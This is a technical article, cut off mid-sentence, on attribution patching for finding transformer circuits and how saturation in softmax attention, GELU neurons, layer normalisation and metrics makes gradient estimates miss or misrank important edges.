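# Integrated gradients and gradient saturation in attribution patching for transformer circuits

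## How patching finds circuits and how gradients estimate it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network compute its outputs. Much of the work on language models looks for *circuits*, which are subgraphs of the model's components and connections that each account for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The direct way to find a circuit is to change the model's internal values one at a time and rerun the model after each change. This takes too many runs in a large model, so researchers often use *attribution patching*, which estimates the effects of all these changes at once from gradients. But a gradient only describes very small changes. If the output is flat around the model's current state (*saturation*), the gradient is near zero and the estimate misses parts that matter. The best-known remedy is integrated gradients,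 which averages gradients along a path between two inputs.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, the *logit*, for every token that could come next. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, each token position has a vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it.

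Two kinds of component do the adding. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately. An attention head moves information between positions. From the residual vector $x_i$ at each position the head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at an earlier position $j$ gives, up to a constant scale, the *attention score* $s_{ij}$. A softmax turns the scores into *attention weights*, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

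$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions an attention head takes information from is separate from what information it takes. Queries and keys determine the positions, and values determine the information. The head's output is linear in the values when the attention weights are fixed, but it is nonlinear in the attention scores because they pass through a softmax.

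Since the residual stream is a sum, the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The graph therefore has an edge from each component to every later one. GPT-2 small, the model used in most circuit experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report that it has 32,491 edges. Counting separate edges for each head's query, key and value inputs gives this total: 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final logits.

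### One behaviour, two inputs

The standard test case is *indirect object identification*, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. The prompt, called the *clean input*, is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The *metric*, a single number that measures the behaviour, is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. At a difference of 3.56, the model gives the correct name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

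The *corrupted input* is a matched prompt that doesn't elicit the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", so that no name repeats and nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John. On their 1,000 sentences, this lowers the mean logit difference from 3.80 to 0.03. The two prompts still share their grammar, the names in the first clause and the expectation that a name comes next. The components that handle these shared features therefore have much the same activations in both runs, so the comparison doesn't pick them out.

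The choice of corruption determines which components remain. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes several corruptions for this task. When the corrupted prompt swaps which of the two names is repeated, patching traces where the model represents the identity and position of the indirect object, while replacing all the names with unrelated ones brings in every relevant component. So a circuit is always relative to a pair of prompts or a distribution of such pairs.

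The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. Others, the S-inhibition heads, carry that signal to the last position, where it changes the queries of a third group, the name movers. The name movers then put less attention weight on "John" and more on "Mary", and copy "Mary" into the output. Much of this circuit therefore works by shifting attention weights, which are computed with a softmax.

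### Activation patching and its cost

*Activation patching* measures how much one part of the model contributes to the metric. We first run the model on the corrupted input and store its activations. We then run it on the clean input, but replace one activation with its stored corrupted value, let everything downstream recompute, and record how much the metric changes. To patch an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, we replace $u$'s output only where it enters $v$. This shifts the input of $v$ by $z'_u - z_u$, where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs. All other components still receive the clean $z_u$.

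One can also patch the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one, and the results may differ. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, corrupting either one in the clean run breaks it, so patching identifies both. If either one is enough, corrupting A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still produces the behaviour. The second case occurs in practice. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads took over their role. Even exact activation patching can therefore miss components that matter, and a gradient method that approximates it well will miss them too.

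Patching takes a lot of computation because each edge needs its own forward pass. One prompt pair in GPT-2 small requires 32,491 passes, and a dataset of 1,000 pairs requires more than 32 million. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output, tries removing each edge in turn, and permanently drops the edge if the model's output distribution barely changes. On one task, completing a span of years with a later year, it kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. But each trial still takes a forward pass, so testing individual neuron activations this way is impractical in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter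 model.

### From one run per edge to one gradient

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a first-order Taylor expansion. Write $L = -M$ for the loss, where $M$ is the metric, so that a rise in $L$ means a weaker behaviour. Hold the clean input fixed and treat $L$ as a function of a single activation, with clean value $z$ and corrupted value $z'$. Then

$$L(z') = L(z) + (z'-z)^\top \nabla L(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}(z'-z)^\top H\,(z'-z) + \dots$$

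where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $z$. Activation patching measures $L(z') - L(z)$ exactly. Attribution patching keeps the first-order term $(z'-z)^\top \nabla L(z)$ and throws the rest away.

For edges there is a further saving. The input of $v$ is a sum with $z_u$ as one of its terms, so nudging $u$'s contribution along the edge has the same effect on $L$ as nudging the whole input of $v$ by the same amount. The gradient for the edge is therefore the gradient at the input of $v$, written $\nabla_v L$, and the score of the edge is

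$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L .$$

All edges into $v$ share one gradient. In GPT-2 small, the 32,491 scores come from 157 activation differences and 445 gradients (three for each head, one for each MLP and one for the logits), and a single backward pass computes all the gradients. Scoring every edge for a prompt pair takes two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, and one backward pass on the clean input. A positive score means that corrupting the edge should weaken the behaviour, and a negative score means that the edge works against it, as some heads in the indirect object circuit do by lowering the logit of the correct name.

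Nanda introduced the idea in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project begun at the AI company Anthropic. Nanda estimated that it would score every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, about 30,000 times faster than activation patching. The expansion is older, and Kramár and colleagues also credit papers from 2016 and 2017 on making neural networks smaller and faster. Nanda patched in the opposite direction from the formula above, putting clean activations into the corrupted run and taking the gradient at the corrupted input. *Attribution Patching* also sketches the version for edges, which recovered some of the known connections on the indirect object task.

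In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) developed that sketch into a complete method called *edge attribution patching* (EAP). They take the gradient at the clean input, average the scores over many prompt pairs, and keep the edges with the largest absolute values. They compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. EAP recovered the known circuit better on two of the three tasks, using a small fraction of the compute.

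### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to turn scored edges into a circuit, which Syed and colleagues use, is to take the top $n$ edges by absolute score. Ranking by absolute value keeps edges that work against the behaviour, which also help determine the model's answer. But the selected edges often leave some heads with incoming edges but no outgoing ones, or the reverse.

Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit greedily, starting with the logits alone. At each step they consider every edge that leads into a component already in the circuit and add the one with the largest absolute score, along with its source component if that is new. Every component then has a route to the output. Some may still have no incoming edge, so they would receive only corrupted input and could contribute nothing from the clean prompt. A pruning step removes these components and their edges, and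 repeats until none remain. In their experiments, greedy selection gave better circuits than the top-$n$ rule.

"Better" here means more *faithful*. To test a circuit, run the model on the clean input while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation, and compute the metric. Call the result $m$. If $b$ is the full model's metric on the clean input and $b'$ its metric on the corrupted input, the normalised faithfulness is

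$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'} .$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full behaviour, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully corrupted model. With the indirect object averages above, $b = 3.80$ and $b' = 0.03$, a circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.20 has a faithfulness of $3.17 / 3.77$, or 0.84. This is just short of Hanna and colleagues' target, which was to recover at least 85% of the behaviour with 1 to 2% of the edges. Scores can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out edges that suppress the behaviour.

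Earlier studies had mostly evaluated circuits by their overlap with circuits found by hand, which can be badly misleading. On the indirect object task, the smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the hand-found components had a faithfulness of zero.

A single faithfulness score still depends on how many edges the circuit includes. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) therefore measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and reports two metrics. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better, and CMD is the area between the curve and the line at 1, where lower is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model do well at a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what lowers its performance. Recent comparisons such as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) are still based on normalised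 faithfulness.

### What the estimate assumes

Attribution patching assumes that the loss is close to linear between the clean and the corrupted value of an activation. Nanda defended this assumption by arguing that a single patch is a small change. The output of one head is a small part of the residual stream, and patching one edge changes even less because it affects only one later component. Experiments on the indirect object task mostly supported this argument. The estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and poor for large patches such as a whole residual stream or the output of the first MLP. Nanda also predicted that the argument would fail even for small patches in circuits that depend on a few attention weights very close to 0 or 1.

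Syed and colleagues made the same assumption and then tested it on a small model that completes Python docstrings. Attribution scores explained only about a quarter of the variance in the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and overall overstated them about twofold. For the worst outliers, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and plotted the metric along the way. The metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the slope at the clean end overestimated the total change. EAP still recovered known circuits well, presumably because choosing edges needs only a roughly correct ranking.

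They also pointed out that the method gives no information when the metric is KL divergence, which Conmy and colleagues had recommended. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original one. At the clean input it is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero and so is every score.

Overestimating an edge's effect does less harm than underestimating it. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter, going down the ranked list and rechecking each candidate with real activation patching, which removes parts that only looked important. This check can miss an edge whose effect was underestimated. The true effect of a patch depends on the slope all the way from $z$ to $z'$, but the estimate uses only the slope at $z$. If the loss is flat at the clean input and changes further along, the edge gets a score near zero however large $z' - z$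 is, and it ranks too low to be rechecked.

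## Why softmax attention can have a gradient near zero

The softmax over a head's attention scores produces these flat regions in two ways. The head may put nearly all of its attention weight on one position, so that a small change in the scores moves almost no weight. Or it may divide its weight among several positions that carry the same information, so that weight moves but the output stays the same. Attribution patching estimates an effect near zero in both cases. In the first case, activation patching may show a large effect, so the estimate can be badly wrong. In the second, changing a single attention score really does have almost no effect, and researchers disagree about whether this makes the score unimportant.

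### The gradient of one attention score

Take one head at one query position, and drop the index $i$ of that position. The scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ enter the softmax and the weights $A_1, \dots, A_n$ leave it. Write $g_j = \partial M / \partial A_j$ for the gradient of the metric with respect to weight $j$. The head's output is $W_O \sum_j A_j v_j$, so

$$g_j = \left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial\, \text{output}}\right)^{\!\top} W_O\, v_j .$$

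In words, $g_j$ is how strongly the information at position $j$ pushes the metric, per unit of attention weight.

A score affects the metric through every weight, since the weights must add up to 1. Raising $s_j$ raises $A_j$ at the rate $A_j(1-A_j)$ and lowers each other weight $A_k$ at the rate $A_j A_k$. The chain rule adds up these effects:

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = A_j(1-A_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k \neq j} A_j A_k\, g_k = A_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k A_k g_k\Big).$$

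The sum on the right is the average contribution of everything the head currently attends to. To first order, then, a score matters only if its position already gets some attention and contributes something different from that average. We can split the formula further. Let $\bar g_{-j}$ be the average of $g$ over the other positions, weighted by their attention. Then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = A_j(1-A_j)\,\big(g_j - \bar g_{-j}\big).$$

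The factor $A_j(1-A_j)$ peaks at 1/4 when position $j$ has half the weight, and it is close to zero when $A_j$ is near 0 or 1. The factor $g_j - \bar g_{-j}$ is close to zero when position $j$ contributes about the same as the others. If either factor vanishes, so does the gradient, however large $g_j$ is. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent formula in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They note that the result seems odd at first, because a tiny change to an attention weight can clearly affect the output while a tiny change to the score behind that weight has almost no effect.

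### One position holds nearly all the weight

Suppose a head attends to two positions with values 1 and 0, and let the metric be the head's output. The attention weights depend only on the gap between the two scores, $d = s_1 - s_2$. The first position's weight is the sigmoid $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, and this weight is also the head's output.

On the clean input the gap is +8, so the output is 0.9997. On the corrupted input the gap is −8, and the output is 0.0003. If patching in the corrupted query reverses the gap, the output drops by 0.999. Attribution patching instead uses the slope at the clean input, which is $0.9997 \times 0.0003$, or about 0.000335. Multiplying this by the change of 16 in the gap gives an estimated drop of about 0.00536, which is too small by a factor of 186.

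The error depends on how decisive the head is:

| Gap on clean / corrupted input | True drop | Estimated drop | True ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | 0.462 | 0.393 | 1.2 |
| +2 / −2 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 1.8 |
| +4 / −4 | 0.964 | 0.141 | 6.8 |
| +8 / −8 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 186 |

For large gaps, the slope shrinks roughly as $e^{-d}$, much faster than the change in the gap grows. Beyond a gap of about 2, the estimate therefore falls while the true effect keeps rising. This distorts the ranking of edges as well as their estimated effect sizes. The head with a gap of 1 scores 73 times as high as the head with a gap of 8, although its true effect is less than half as large.

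Real heads attend to many positions, but the two-position case covers more than it seems to. As Kramár and colleagues note, the softmax becomes a sigmoid whenever only one key varies. Explicitly,

$$A_j = \sigma\Big(s_j - \log \sum_{k \neq j} e^{s_k}\Big),$$

and the other positions share the remaining weight in unchanged proportions. More competitors only shift the point where the curve is steepest. Against one competitor with a score of 0, position $j$ gets half the weight at $s_j = 0$. Against 100 such competitors it needs a score of about 4.6.

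A flat region at the corrupted end causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If the gap is 0 on the clean input and −8 on the corrupted one, the slope at the clean end is 1/4 and the estimated drop is 2, but the output starts at 0.5 and can't fall below 0. Syed and colleagues' worst outliers show the same pattern.

### Queries and keys suffer, but values do not

The score is a dot product of a query and a key. Up to the constant scale, the gradient at the query is therefore $\sum_j (\partial M/\partial s_j)\, k_j$, and the gradient at key $j$ is $(\partial M/\partial s_j)\, q$, summed over all the queries that can attend to position $j$. Every path back through a query or a key includes the score gradient as a factor. A factor of 0.0003 shrinks the estimate for everything upstream that acts along that path. If the path goes through two heads with this factor, the factors multiply to about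 $10^{-7}$.

Values don't pass through the softmax, so with the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is linear in $v_j$, and the gradient at $v_j$ has a factor of $A_j$ instead of $A_j(1-A_j)$. In the example with a gap of 8, changing the first value from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.9997, exactly as attribution patching predicts. For the same head in the same state, the estimate is therefore exact for the value but 186 times too small for the query. Nonlinearities later in the model can still distort both estimates. The gradient is also small for a value at a position that receives almost no attention, but this is correct because patching that value has almost no effect.

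In a circuit, a near-zero softmax gradient would hide the parts that determine where a head attends, but not the parts that determine what it copies. The indirect object circuit depends on both, since its S-inhibition heads act through the queries of the name movers. If a name mover's attention weight were very close to 1 on the clean prompt, attribution patching would still find the name mover and the source of its values, but it would assign almost no effect to the edge from the S-inhibition heads into its query. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem in GPT-2 small on this task, since Nanda found the estimates for queries and keys to be good.

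### Missed queries and keys in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues found such errors in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. One test used a single pair of prompts. The clean prompt names Barcelona and leaves the country for the model to fill in, and the corrupted prompt replaces Barcelona with Beijing. Their metric was the log probability of the correct answer, "Spain". For every head and token position, they patched the query, key, value and output separately and measured the true effect of each patch. They plotted each part's rank by true effect against its rank by attribution patching's estimate.

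The plot has many false negatives, which are parts with a large true effect that attribution patching ranks far down the list. Queries and keys are especially common among them. For each query and key, the plot also shows the largest change the patch makes to the head's attention weights. Patching many of the missed queries and keys changes attention substantially. We would expect this if the softmax is flat at the clean input but the patch moves the scores out of the flat region.

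AtP* recalculated the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and kept the linear approximation for the rest of the model. This removed many of the false negatives. Since the correction changes only how the method handles the softmax, the softmax must have caused those errors. This is stronger evidence than a large shift in attention, which doesn't prove that saturation caused the error.

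This plot compares ranks, not sizes, for one prompt pair, so it shows that saturation hides important queries and keys in a large model, but not what share of a typical circuit is missed. Cancellation can also cause false negatives. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in the gradient's estimate of one can make the total appear close to zero. The activation functions in MLPs also have flat regions, which cause errors much like those in attention.

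Since the plot takes activation patching as the truth, it can't reveal parts that matter but have little effect when patched alone.

### Several positions carry the same information

Edin and colleagues describe how this can happen inside a single attention head, an effect they call *attention self-repair*. In their example, a head attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we ablate the first score, by lowering it until the position gets no weight, the softmax moves all the weight to the second position. The second value is also 1, so the output doesn't change. Ablating only the second score has no effect either. But if we ablate both, the weight goes to the third position and the output drops to 0.

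The gradient formula gives zero for the first two scores. $A_1(1-A_1)$ is 1/4, its maximum, so neither weight is saturated. The gradient vanishes because $g_1$ and $\bar g_{-1}$ are both 1, so raising the first score increases the first position's contribution by as much as it reduces the second's.

Softmax weights are never exactly 0, so it helps to redo the example with actual scores. Give the three positions scores of 8, 8 and 0, and let the corrupted input lower a score from 8 to −8. This is what patching does to the output, and what attribution patching predicts:

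| Scores changed | True drop | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Both together | 0.999 | 0.003 |

For a single score, both numbers are negligible next to an output of 1, so attribution patching and activation patching both show that the score hardly matters. In the two-position example, by contrast, activation patching showed an effect of 0.999 that the gradient missed. Here the estimate fails only when both scores change together, because two positions with equal values act like one position with their combined weight. That weight is 0.9998, so the combined position is saturated even though neither position is saturated alone.

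Edin and colleagues prove the general result by splitting the positions into two groups. For a small threshold $\epsilon$, they call a position significant if its weight is above $\epsilon$ and negligible otherwise. They assume that $g$ has the same value at all significant positions, and they write the gradient as

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If $j$ is significant, every term with another significant position is zero, because $g_j = g_k$. The remaining terms have weights of at most $\epsilon$, so

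$$\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j}\right| \le \epsilon\, A_j \sum_{k\ \text{negligible}} |g_j - g_k| .$$

As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the gradient vanishes.

The assumption requires only that the value vectors have the same first-order effect on the metric, so they need not be identical. Pointing in the same direction is not enough, because a vector twice as long has twice the effect.

The bound is loose for long prompts. With 300 negligible positions and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it allows a gradient of up to $3A_j$ times the average difference in $g$, which is unreachable if the differences are about equal. The same sum gives a tighter bound. If the negligible positions have a total weight of $R$, the gradient is at most $A_j R$ times the largest difference $|g_j - g_k|$. So attention self-repair brings the gradient close to zero when the similar positions *together* hold nearly all the weight,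 but not necessarily when many small weights elsewhere add up to a half.

Researchers had already found self-repair between components, such as the backup heads that replace the name movers in the indirect object circuit. Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text. They compared the drop in the correct word's logit with the amount the head had contributed directly. If a head contributed 0.5 and the logit fell by only 0.2, later parts of the model had made up for 0.3. This repair was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly between prompts. Part of it, possibly 30%, came from layer normalisation, which amplifies what remains of the residual stream when ablating a head shrinks it. Attention self-repair needs no later component, because the weights have to add up to 1 and lowering one raises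 the others.

### Separate and joint ablation in trained models

To see whether trained models behave this way, Edin and colleagues searched several small and medium-sized models for heads that roughly meet the assumption of their proof. A head has a separate set of attention weights at each query position. They kept a set if it included one of the most important 1% of weights, measured by $g_j A_j$, and had weights above 0.01 at two or more positions. They counted it as self-repair if $g$ was nearly constant across those positions, with a standard deviation below a tenth of the mean.

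In each of these cases they ablated the two largest scores separately, added up the two effects, and compared the sum with the effect of ablating both at once. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia text, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum. They found similar results in Gemma and Qwen models, and when they ablated three scores instead of two. Every input contained cases of self-repair, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset.

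Part of this result is unsurprising because they looked for heads whose important positions contribute equally, and the algebra implies that such heads will compensate for the loss of one position if those positions hold most of the weight. The comparison confirms that the effect is substantial in real models, where the contributions are only roughly equal. The counts are harder to interpret because the number of candidates is also large. Even GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, computes 43,200 sets of attention weights for a 300-token prompt. The counts also don't measure how often a corrupted prompt would change both scores, which is when the redundancy matters for a circuit.

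Kramár et al. looked for parts whose individual patching effect is large but whose gradient is small, while Edin et al. looked for scores whose individual effect is small but whose joint effect is large. Because they measured different things, we can't compare their results to decide which problem is more common.

### Should a redundant score count as important?

Edin and colleagues argue that an attribution method should estimate what happens when redundant attention scores change together. They use an analogy from Judea Pearl's work on causality, in which two soldiers shoot at a prisoner and either shot alone would be fatal. Preventing one soldier from firing doesn't save the prisoner, so if we test the soldiers one at a time, both seem innocent. We only see their responsibility if we prevent both from firing. Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, modifies the backward pass to estimate the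 effect of changing the scores together.

The analogy fits circuits well because a faithfulness test corrupts everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose two edges each support one of two redundant attention scores, and both edges get an attribution score of zero, so they stay out of the circuit. The test then corrupts both, and the behaviour disappears. The circuit needs only one of them, since the softmax will move the attention weight to whichever position keeps its clean score. Giving both edges full credit prevents the failure but makes the circuit larger than necessary.

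The analogy is less helpful for predicting what one patch will do, because we would need to know which soldiers to stop together. Edin and colleagues accept that the right quantity depends on the causal question. We should estimate the joint effect if a change upstream would alter several interacting scores, and the individual effect otherwise. GIM is built on the assumption that every change alters all of them, which they call naive. It is difficult to find out which scores a change in an early layer will affect, since the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

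It is easier to tell whether the estimate is wrong when the patch is at the head itself. A key at one position enters only one score for each query, so patching it leaves the redundant scores unchanged. The query enters every score, so patching it can change all the redundant scores at once. If the corrupted query lowers both scores in the numerical example from 8 to −8, activation patching measures a drop of 0.999 while attribution patching predicts 0.003, so the estimate is wrong on either view of importance.

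The same can happen with keys in EAP. Kramár and colleagues treat the key at each token position as a separate part, but an EAP edge covers every position. Patching an edge into a head's key input therefore replaces one component's contribution to the keys at all positions, which can lower several redundant scores together. When this happens, activation patching of the single edge measures the joint effect, but the gradient doesn't capture it.

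## Where gradients vanish between the corrupted and the clean input

Attribution patching takes its gradient at the clean input only. Methods that use gradients at other points usually choose those points on the straight path $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, which runs from the corrupted input at $\alpha = 0$ to the clean input at $\alpha = 1$. For a head that attends decisively on both inputs, the gradient along this path is near zero at both ends and large only in a short stretch between them. MLPs, layer normalisation and the metric can also bring the gradient close to zero, and the researchers who looked for the cause of these flat regions in whole models traced them mainly to MLPs.

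### An attention score along the straight path

Suppose we draw the path in embedding space, by mixing the token embeddings of the two prompts before the first layer. Write $\Delta_i = x_i - x'_i$ for the difference at position $i$, and $q'_i$ and $k'_j$ for the query and key on the corrupted input. Without layer normalisation, the queries and keys of the first attention layer are linear in the embeddings, so both move at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. Their dot product is quadratic:

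$$s_{ij}(\alpha) = q'_i \cdot k'_j + \alpha\big(q'_i \cdot W_K\Delta_j + W_Q\Delta_i \cdot k'_j\big) + \alpha^2\, W_Q\Delta_i \cdot W_K\Delta_j .$$

The gap between two scores is then also quadratic in $\alpha$. A score's squared term is zero unless both the query and key positions differ between the prompts. In the indirect object task, only one token changes, from the second "John" to "Sally". Only the key changes when a later position attends to that token, and only the query changes when that token attends to an earlier position. So the squared term appears only where the changed token attends to itself, and every other score in the layer is linear or constant.

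The softmax turns this smooth change into a step. Take the head from earlier that attends to two positions with values 1 and 0, and let the gap between its scores go from −8 on the corrupted input to +8 on the clean one. If the gap is linear in $\alpha$, it equals $-8 + 16\alpha$, and the head's output is $\sigma(-8 + 16\alpha)$. The output's slope with respect to $\alpha$ is $16\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$. It peaks at 4 halfway along the path and is below a tenth of that peak when the gap exceeds 3.64 in either direction, which happens for $\alpha$ below 0.27 and above 0.73, about 55% of the path.

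A larger gap narrows the steep part. In this table, "flat" means a slope below a tenth of the peak:

| Gap on clean / corrupted input | Peak slope | Steep part of the path | Flat share of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 / −2 | 1 | all of it | 0% |
| +4 / −4 | 2 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 9% |
| +8 / −8 | 4 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 55% |
| +16 / −16 | 8 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 77% |

Once the gap is large, doubling it halves the width of the steep part and doubles its slope. If a head spreads its attention over several positions on both inputs, there is no flat part.

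The step need not be in the middle. If the gap goes from −2 to +14, the steep part covers the first 35% of the path and the rest is flat. The squared term can also shift the step. If the query doubles from 2 to 4 while the difference between the two keys goes from −4 to 2, the gap still runs from −8 to +8, but it is now $-8 + 4\alpha + 12\alpha^2$, which changes slowly at first and quickly later. The steep part lies between 0.48 and 0.84, so 64% of the path is flat, most of it near the corrupted end.

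Deeper layers have no simple formula, because the activations that enter a head have already passed through other heads and MLPs. The step-like output of one head can then feed into another head. Suppose the output of the head with a gap of ±8 sets the scores of a second head with the same gap. The steep part of the second head's output covers only 11% of the path, compared with 45% for the first head.

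### The gradient at one edge in GPT-2

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, measured such a profile in a trained model by computing the gradient of the loss for an edge from the indirect object task at five steps along the straight path. The gradient stayed near zero for $\alpha$ in [0, 0.2] and [0.8, 1], and varied only between those ranges. They call a segment of the path a *saturation region* of an edge $(u,v)$ if the gradient of the loss at the input of $v$ stays close to zero there. Because of this saturation, they replace the straight path with an adaptive one.

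Five steps are too few to locate a flat region precisely. Their formula averages the gradients at $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The limits of 0.2 and 0.8 are points on this grid, and the gradient could start to rise anywhere between neighboring points. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from a softmax that is saturated at both ends. At the same five points, the head with a gap of ±8 has slopes of 3%, 56%, 56%, 3% and 0.1% of its peak.

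The five numbers don't identify the softmax as the cause, because other mechanisms would produce the same values. A flattening output metric is an unlikely cause, since Zhang and colleagues score this task by logit difference, which, unlike a probability, doesn't go flat when the model becomes confident. The measurement also covers only one edge, and another edge in the same circuit may have flat regions elsewhere or none.

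Their definition sets no threshold for "close to zero". A saturation region does not always cause an error. If the gradient at an edge is zero throughout a segment, moving that edge's activation through the segment leaves the loss unchanged.

### MLP neurons are flat when they are off

An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. GPT-2 uses GELU, which is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For large positive $x$ the output is close to $x$, with a slope near 1. For large negative $x$ both the output and the slope are close to zero.

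*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a paper on why language models overstate their confidence, explains its use of integrated gradients by saying that a fully activated neuron has a near-zero gradient. This is true of a sigmoid or tanh neuron, whose output levels off at high inputs. But a GELU neuron has its full slope when it is fully on, and loses its gradient when it is off.

Trained neurons are off most of the time. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) sampled 400 neurons in the language model Phi-2 and found that the median neuron had a positive activation at 7.6% of token positions, compared with 48% in a randomly initialised model.

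Suppose a neuron's input is −3 on the clean prompt and +3 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted input raises the neuron's output by 3, but the slope at −3 is about −0.012, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.07. If the clean input is +3 and the corrupted input is −3, the slope at the clean input is slightly above 1, so the estimate is about twice the true change.

A single GELU neuron therefore goes flat at one end of the path, but two neurons can make a step that is flat at both ends. If one switches on at an input of −1, the other switches on at +1, and they write to the residual stream with opposite signs, their sum is close to 0 for low inputs, rises in between, and stays close to 2 for high inputs. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, so it can build many such steps.

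### Layer normalisation and large patches

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation, so its output depends on the vector's direction, not its length, apart from learned constants. Its gradient is inversely proportional to the length, so when the residual stream is large, a given change in it has little effect on the next component's input.

This can hide the effect of removing a large part of the residual stream. Suppose the stream consists of a component of size 10 and an orthogonal component of size 1 that the metric depends on. After normalisation, the small component has size $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1. If a patch removes the large component, the small one grows to 1, a rise of 0.9. The gradient predicts a rise of only 0.1, about a ninth of the actual rise. A single edge rarely carries so much of the stream, so this error should matter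 more for patches to whole layers.

Layer normalisation also distorts the straight path. The midpoint between two vectors of equal length is shorter than either of them. If the two are at right angles, the normalised vector turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. This makes the middle of the path steeper and the ends flatter, but the softmax can change gradients by much more than a factor of two.

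### Metrics with flat regions of their own

A metric can barely change even when the model's logits are still changing. If the metric is the probability $p$ of the correct answer, its slope with respect to that answer's logit is $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Suppose "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers in the indirect object task. At the average logit difference of 3.56, "Mary" would have a probability of 0.97 and the slope would be 0.027, about a ninth of its value when the two names are equally likely.

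With only two answers, the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every edge on a given prompt, so it doesn't change their ranking. But researchers average scores over many prompts, and a prompt with $p = 0.5$ then counts about 25 times as much as one with $p = 0.99$. The prompts on which the model performs the behaviour most reliably therefore hardly contribute. The logit difference avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues use it for three of their six tasks and a difference of probabilities for the other three, which are subject-verb agreement, naming a broader category, and completing a span of years.

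The problem is more severe with KL divergence, which gives every edge a score of zero at the clean input. Its gradient with respect to the patched model's logits is $q - p$, where $p$ is the clean output distribution and $q$ the patched one, and the two are equal at the clean input. Every edge's gradient passes through the logits, so even edges that carry values and never pass through a saturated softmax score zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics instead.

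The cause is different from saturation, because the clean input is the bottom of a bowl. Close to it,

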